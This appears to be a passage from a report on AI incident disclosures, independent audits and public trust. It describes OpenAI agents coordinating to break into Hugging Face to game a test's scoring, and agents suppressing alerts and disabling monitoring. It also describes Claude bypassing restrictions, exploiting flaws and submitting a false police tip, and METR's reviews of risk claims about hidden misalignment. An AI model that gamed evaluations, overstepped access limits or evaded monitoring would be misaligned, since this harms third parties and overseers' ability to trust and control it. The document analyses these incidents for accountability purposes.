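OpenAI invited two outside groups to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

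The investigators, METR and Redwood, also revised OpenAI's explanation. In July the company had said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system into accepting them.

OpenAI set the period METR investigated, which left out the early warnings in May and the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the work. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admitted that it had considered whether companies would invite outsiders in again when making some editing decisions, but it stood by its findings.

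One reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for allowing an independent investigation. The reader wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

### How news of the break-in spread

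In Kasperson and colleagues' framework, each person or organisation that passes on news of an event also adds an interpretation. OpenAI's first statement called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Fatimah (2026) combined reports from three international news agencies under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, but the company's statement did not contain the word "rogue". The word suggests a machine in revolt, and makes it easy to forget that people had designed the test and failed to watch it.

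Journalists also called the break-in a "warning shot" before OpenAI did. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) appeared on 22 July, and five weeks later OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot "for us and for the world". OpenAI was frankly admitting the danger, but it was also presenting the break-in as everybody's problem, which reflects better on the company than attributing the break-in to its own poor monitoring would.

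Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, and examines why it attracted so much attention. One plausible reason is that the hack had a victim outside OpenAI, and the victim had reported it to law enforcement before knowing who was responsible. This made the story hard to dismiss as a lab result with no real-world effects or as something OpenAI had made up for marketing.

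Fifteen state attorneys general responded by telling OpenAI to preserve its records, and wrote that the company was unable or unwilling to ensure the safety of its products, according to *The great misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026). Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 23 July that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down. This was only two days after OpenAI's statement, so they had probably begun drafting the bill earlier.

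On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that some of its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Hugging Face complained that the safety filters on leading commercial models had blocked its attempts to analyse the break-in, so it had to use a freely downloadable model instead. This gave some security experts a new reason to resent safeguards.

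Ordinary Americans seem to have noticed much less of this. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of the break-in.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on other unintended actions by its Claude models in tests and internal use. Claude had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have and bypassed restrictions to reach some public data, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said that in most cases, when Claude could not finish a task, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

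The case that drew the most attention did little practical harm. The Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip system marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

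Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself found the tip only after more than two months. If so, Anthropic told the police within about three weeks of finding out, and most of the delay came from a failure to notice, as at OpenAI, rather than a decision to hide something.

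News coverage tended to blur this distinction. The summary of Landymore (2026), *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, says that Anthropic did not inform the police for months, which readers could easily take to mean that the company had known all along. The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, is more alarming than Anthropic's description of the actions as unintended, though exploiting a flaw to run commands is close to breaking in.

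Anthropic also lost control of the timing. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) carried the police's account before Anthropic published its report. Anthropic was right to warn the police first, but many people probably heard of the tip as an accusation by the police, even though Anthropic had discovered it.

The October report had consequences beyond Philadelphia. IANS links it to a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations.

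### The missing polls

No published poll isolates the effect of either disclosure on trust. The Morning Consult brand figures described earlier end in April 2026, before both disclosures. Simply comparing them with a poll from that autumn would not isolate the effect either, because Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown came in September, between the two disclosures.

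Morning Consult runs its survey continuously, so researchers could compare the change in trust in OpenAI in the days after 21 July with the change for a company that was not involved, such as Google. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used this method to study vaccination in Pakistan. The comparison would understate the damage to trust in OpenAI if people blamed all AI companies for the break-in.

Even that would measure the combined effect of the break-in and the confession. To separate them, an experiment could give everyone the same account of the break-in, but tell some people that OpenAI had revealed its own role and others that Hugging Face had traced the attack to OpenAI. It should also measure belief in OpenAI's next safety claim separately from fear of AI, because a confession could easily increase both. Candour had a similar double effect in Petersen and colleagues' vaccine experiments.

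### How much a confession reveals

A confession is better evidence of candour if the company could have kept the secret. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a company is candid or secretive. A candid company would report 90% of the incidents it finds. A secretive one would report only 10% of those that nobody else is likely to discover, but 80% of those likely to come out anyway. Bayes' rule then gives:

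| Would the incident probably have come out anyway? | Chance that the company is candid, after it confesses |
|---|---|
| No | 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% |
| Yes | 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40) = 53% |

The Philadelphia tip closely resembles the case in the first row. The message lay unread in a spam folder, and without Anthropic's call the police might never have learned where it came from. OpenAI's admission in July is harder to place. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 attack events and contacted law enforcement, so OpenAI had reason to fear discovery, but nobody outside the company is known to have identified it as responsible by then.

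Anthropic was also under some pressure to be open. It was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and investors could have sued if they later discovered that it had hidden such incidents. It also reassured the public about what it disclosed. In a September assessment of the incidents it had disclosed in July, it stressed that Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence, a contrast with OpenAI's agents that anyone following the news would have recognised.

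### Honesty, proof of danger or damage control

People who read OpenAI's July statement drew very different conclusions from it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* praised the company for disclosing other problems with its models' behaviour the day before. METR and Redwood later called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent.

Several critics saw the statement as damage control. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, thought the incident made both companies look suspiciously good, with OpenAI displaying a frightening ability while "playing the responsible adult". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected that talk of a model going rogue shifted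 the blame from the company to its product. That same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington pressing for the quick release of the company's latest model.

This suspicion was reasonable in July, because OpenAI had announced the break-in under a headline about its partnership with the victim and had said little about its own mistakes. The suspicion fits the August report less well, since a company interested only in its image would hardly have volunteered that its staff had seen warning signs in May. That report also confirmed much of what Hutchins had said about poor isolation and monitoring, so readers could trust OpenAI's account more while thinking worse of how it ran its tests.

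People who took the break-in as proof of danger had the least need to trust OpenAI, because Hugging Face had confirmed the attack and outside investigators had read the agents' messages. The break-in is strong evidence that AI agents can defeat security measures and do things nobody asked them to do. It is weaker evidence about products on sale, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test. However, one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a public product.

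### When a confession becomes evidence

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta also called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

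The attorneys general had left open whether OpenAI was unable or unwilling to make its products safe. Bonta's lawsuit alleges dishonesty as well as carelessness. If Kim and colleagues' results apply to companies, admissions that might have repaired trust after a mistake will do much less to repair it among people who believe Bonta. OpenAI's reply roughly followed the pattern that worked in the experiments. OpenAI accepted that its models had misbehaved and listed its improvements, but objected that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

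Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI, including its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its November finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other AI companies have probably noticed that he would have had less evidence if OpenAI had published less.

In its lawsuit, California calls the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such a count can include only incidents that someone noticed and reported. Suppose one company detects and publishes nine of its 10 incidents, while another detects and publishes three of its 30. Judged by the published totals, the first company would seem three times as dangerous, although it had a third as many incidents.

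## Whether outside checks make AI safety claims more believable

An AI company that publishes fewer incidents than a competitor may still be more dangerous, and an examiner with access to both companies' records could see this. Most Americans want this kind of checking. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of those companies.

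Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey that asked who should test AI systems before release. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself.

People who want AI checked may not believe the result. In the Gallup survey, 30% of those who wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who wanted the fastest possible development. Some people may want AI tested because they expect it to fail.

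### What raises trust in an AI company

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to grade short descriptions of invented companies to find out what makes people trust an AI company. The descriptions varied in five respects, each with three versions, making 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 27 of them after some practice.

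| Description of the company | Compared with | Change in average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fully explains how its AI works | Explains nothing | +1.82 |
| Explains selectively | Explains nothing | +0.87 |
| Considers the benefits to society and uses customers' feedback | Does neither | +1.52 |
| Follows international industry standards | Follows its own standards | +0.62 |
| Follows national industry standards | Follows its own standards | +0.47 |
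| Its AI copes with many complex situations | Copes only with standard ones | +0.14 |

By these estimates, the least trusted combination would get a grade of about 2.9 and the most trusted about 7.4. Following international standards accounts for about a seventh of that difference. However, when participants compared two companies that each had one bad feature, they split almost evenly between one that explained nothing and one that followed only its own standards, so the lack of outside standards put people off about as much as secrecy did.

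The experiment probably measures what people want from a company more than what they would believe. Participants had to take each description as true, whereas a real company would be describing itself. Nobody in the descriptions checked whether the company followed the standards, and Prissé and colleagues left certification out of the design. They also point out that participants valued explanations they might not understand, perhaps because they expected others to evaluate the explanations. If so, people want openness partly because they want outside checking.

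Studies of certification labels have given mixed results. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that a label increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found that a trust seal generally made no difference but helped among people who trusted the institution that issued it. A possible reason, which Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) mention in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, is that labels work best for systems that seem moderately trustworthy and do little for those that people already trust or distrust strongly.

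Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers and other practitioners, about labels showing an AI model's accuracy and energy use. The credibility of the label's issuer strongly affected their trust, but they disagreed about whether the issuer had to be independent of the developer. A label seems to make trust depend on its issuer, so it can help only if people trust the issuer more than they trust the developer.

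### METR's review of a low-risk claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low for its models as of July, up from very low in February. Its unusually detailed argument had eight parts. Among other things, Anthropic considered it unlikely that the models had strong hidden abilities and very unlikely that they had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also thought its safeguards would probably prevent many kinds of harm.

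Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, the evaluator that also investigated OpenAI's agents.

The review appeared on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, but it supported some parts of the argument much more than others.

| Part of Anthropic's argument | METR's verdict |
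|---|---|
| The overall risk is low | Agreed, as a best guess |
| The models' abilities are limited | Agreed, and gave this as the main reason the risk was low |
| Serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely | Called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| Safeguards would probably prevent harm | Relied on them much less, and thought monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested |

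METR was also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters because abilities are the part of the argument most likely to change. For a catastrophe of this kind, a model must be misaligned, be able to cause the harm and get past the safeguards. Suppose a company and a reviewer multiply their estimates of these three chances, using invented figures:

| | Company | Reviewer |
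|---|---|---|
| Model is misaligned | 1% | 10% |
| Safeguards fail | 20% | 50% |
| Model is able to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 0.4% |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | **0.02%** | **0.02%** |
| Chance if a later model is 50% likely to be able | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The two agree exactly about today's model, but their estimates for the later one differ by a factor of 25. Someone who heard only that an independent reviewer had confirmed the low risk would not know about this disagreement.

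METR had reached a similar verdict in May. Anthropic argued in a February report that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Together, the two reviews give readers reason to trust Anthropic's conclusions somewhat more but its reasoning somewhat less.

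### What METR saw and what it could publish

For the October review, METR read Anthropic's internal report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made METR think less of the monitoring. The public version had therefore made this safeguard look better than it was, and outsiders learned this only because METR told them.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it removed nothing, and its comments led to small changes that did not alter their conclusions. The review is more credible because METR disclosed these terms. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only those the company is willing to have published.

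METR later got much more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team had six members and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence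 METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep the information from helping other AI developers.

METR saw more evidence for this assessment than for the October review, but it also had to withhold more. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors and could also make the technology more dangerous. The public still has to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed.

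Even so, a reviewer can add information that a company's public report leaves out. Anthropic publicly described a large speed-up in its research from AI, but one below a factor of two. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but many readers would have taken it to mean much less than 1.97.

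News of the reviews changed as it spread. Mowshowitz fairly summarised the October review in a heading, writing that METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. The November findings reached a wider audience through ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). According to its summary, Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. Most of the METR staff involved had judged more narrowly that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Neither the headline nor the summary mentioned that METR thought the risk had been low. An outside check can therefore support a company's safety claim and still lead to news coverage that makes the company look worse.

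### Making a false claim expensive

A company gives up little by agreeing to an audit it can end whenever it likes. It can make its claims more credible by arranging to lose something if they turn out false.

Legal liability can do this. Suppose a company would earn G by releasing a model and would have to pay L if the model caused serious harm. If a dangerous model would cause such harm with probability d and a safe one with probability s, the company profits from releasing only the safe model when:

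s × L < G < d × L

If a company would earn $1 billion from releasing a model, and the chance of harm is 25% for a dangerous model and 1% for a safe one, liability for that harm would have to be between $4 billion and $100 billion for only the safe model to be profitable. If the liability were only $10 million, the company would profit from releasing either model, so listeners could learn nothing about safety from the release. Cruise's penalties for its incomplete accident reports were less than $10 million.

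Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because no company can pay more than it is worth. It also cannot make a company disclose a danger it hasn't noticed, though it does give the company a reason to look. Insurance could help, since an insurer that would have to pay for the harm has its own reason to examine the model.

A promise to stop work if a model proves dangerous can also make a company's safety claims more believable, but only if the company cannot easily withdraw it. Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 showed how weak a voluntary promise can be. A commitment in a contract or a law would be much harder to abandon.

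Some expensive acts are weak evidence of safety. Amodei's list of Anthropic's sacrifices includes giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The gift may well be generous, but it costs about the same whether the company's models are safe or dangerous. TEPCO's payment to Niigata Prefecture was weak evidence for the same reason.

Giving outsiders the power to stop a release would be much more informative. The citizens' board that impressed Slovic's students had similar power over a nuclear plant. Suppose a company would accept such a board for 60% of its safe models but only 15% of its dangerous ones. A listener who first put the chance of danger at 20% should lower it to about 6% when the company accepts the board, before anyone has tested the model. If the board then uses the tester from the earlier example, who passes 95% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones, a pass lowers the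 estimate to about 2%.

The board would also block some safe models, and people would argue about who should sit on it. But many Americans might accept the delay. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for outside audits. They argue that AI companies cannot earn well-founded trust just by publishing more, because many of the important details are confidential for good reasons and interpreting them takes expertise. An auditor could examine this material privately and publish conclusions that others could rely on.

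Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. The researchers recommend the second level as a near-term goal for leading companies. They also want audit findings to expire when a model or its safeguards change, which would address the problem with METR's agreement about the July models.

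Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and these organisations would get more work if auditing increased. That is a reason to examine the contributors' argument carefully, but the problem of confidential evidence is real regardless of who raises it.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that when buyers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, they discount everyone's claims equally, so a company gains little by being careful. Publishing its weaknesses can even count against it. California, for example, drew on OpenAI's admissions in a lawsuit. Careful companies could benefit from independent certification, provided careless ones could not easily get it too.

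In September 2026, AI executives and President Trump agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes it as voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

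The table compares these auditors with METR's two recent reviews of Anthropic. Where the Accord's announced terms leave a question open, the entry gives the likely result of letting companies hire their own auditors.

| | October review | November assessment | Accord's auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Each company |
| Who pays? | METR takes no cash from AI companies | METR takes no cash from AI companies | Probably the company |
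| What may the auditor see? | The internal risk report | Extensive non-public data | Probably whatever the contract allows |
| What may the auditor publish? | Anything Anthropic did not veto or remove | Its main conclusions, but not all the evidence | Probably whatever the contract allows |
| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | No penalty in the announced terms |

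Letting a company choose which audit to publish makes a favourable report less informative, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each pass 95% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones, and make their mistakes independently. A company that can hire all three and publish only a favourable report will get at least one pass for 66% of dangerous systems (1 − 0.7³) and nearly all safe ones. A published pass would then lower a listener's estimate of danger from 20% to only 14%, compared with 7% if the company had hired one auditor and had to publish the result. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for all audits partly to prevent companies from shopping around.

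The Accord could still be useful, because an auditor who finds a serious problem may persuade a company to fix it even if the public never hears about it. That would make the technology safer without giving outsiders much more reason to believe the company. For that, they would need to know the terms the auditor works under and see the unfavourable reports too.

### When distrust passes to the auditor

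People who distrust an AI company may come to distrust anyone who vouches for it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic to be an effective check. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models.

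Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The strongest objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

The October review, which appeared a month after Gyges's article, is some evidence against the suspicion of favouritism, because an evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have called the company's report far from adequate. The review does not resolve the objection about power, since METR could criticise the company but could not make it do anything.

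Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its evaluators include Accenture, a consultancy that also helps businesses adopt Claude. Accenture might do excellent work, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

Financial auditing has a well-known example of what can go wrong when a company pays its outside checker. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the next month Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about the company.

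Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after this admission, as if investors had lost faith in those clients' accounts too. The fall was larger for clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron. But Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) argued that other news affecting those clients could explain the fall, so the share prices are uncertain evidence that distrust spread from the auditor to the companies it had vouched for. The damage to Andersen is much clearer, since its clients left and it stopped auditing public companies within months.

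Credit rating agencies kept their business after they lost credibility. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. A US government inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Investors still used the agencies, partly because many financial rules and contracts referred to their ratings. AI audits could likewise become a routine requirement even if few people believe the results.

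An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more honest. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories and changed this arrangement for about half of them, chosen at random. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

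AI risk is much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so an auditor's work would be harder to recheck. The experiment also tested whether auditors told the truth, but not whether the public believed them. If most people never learn who appointed an AI company's auditor, a system that made auditors much more honest might still do little to change their minds.
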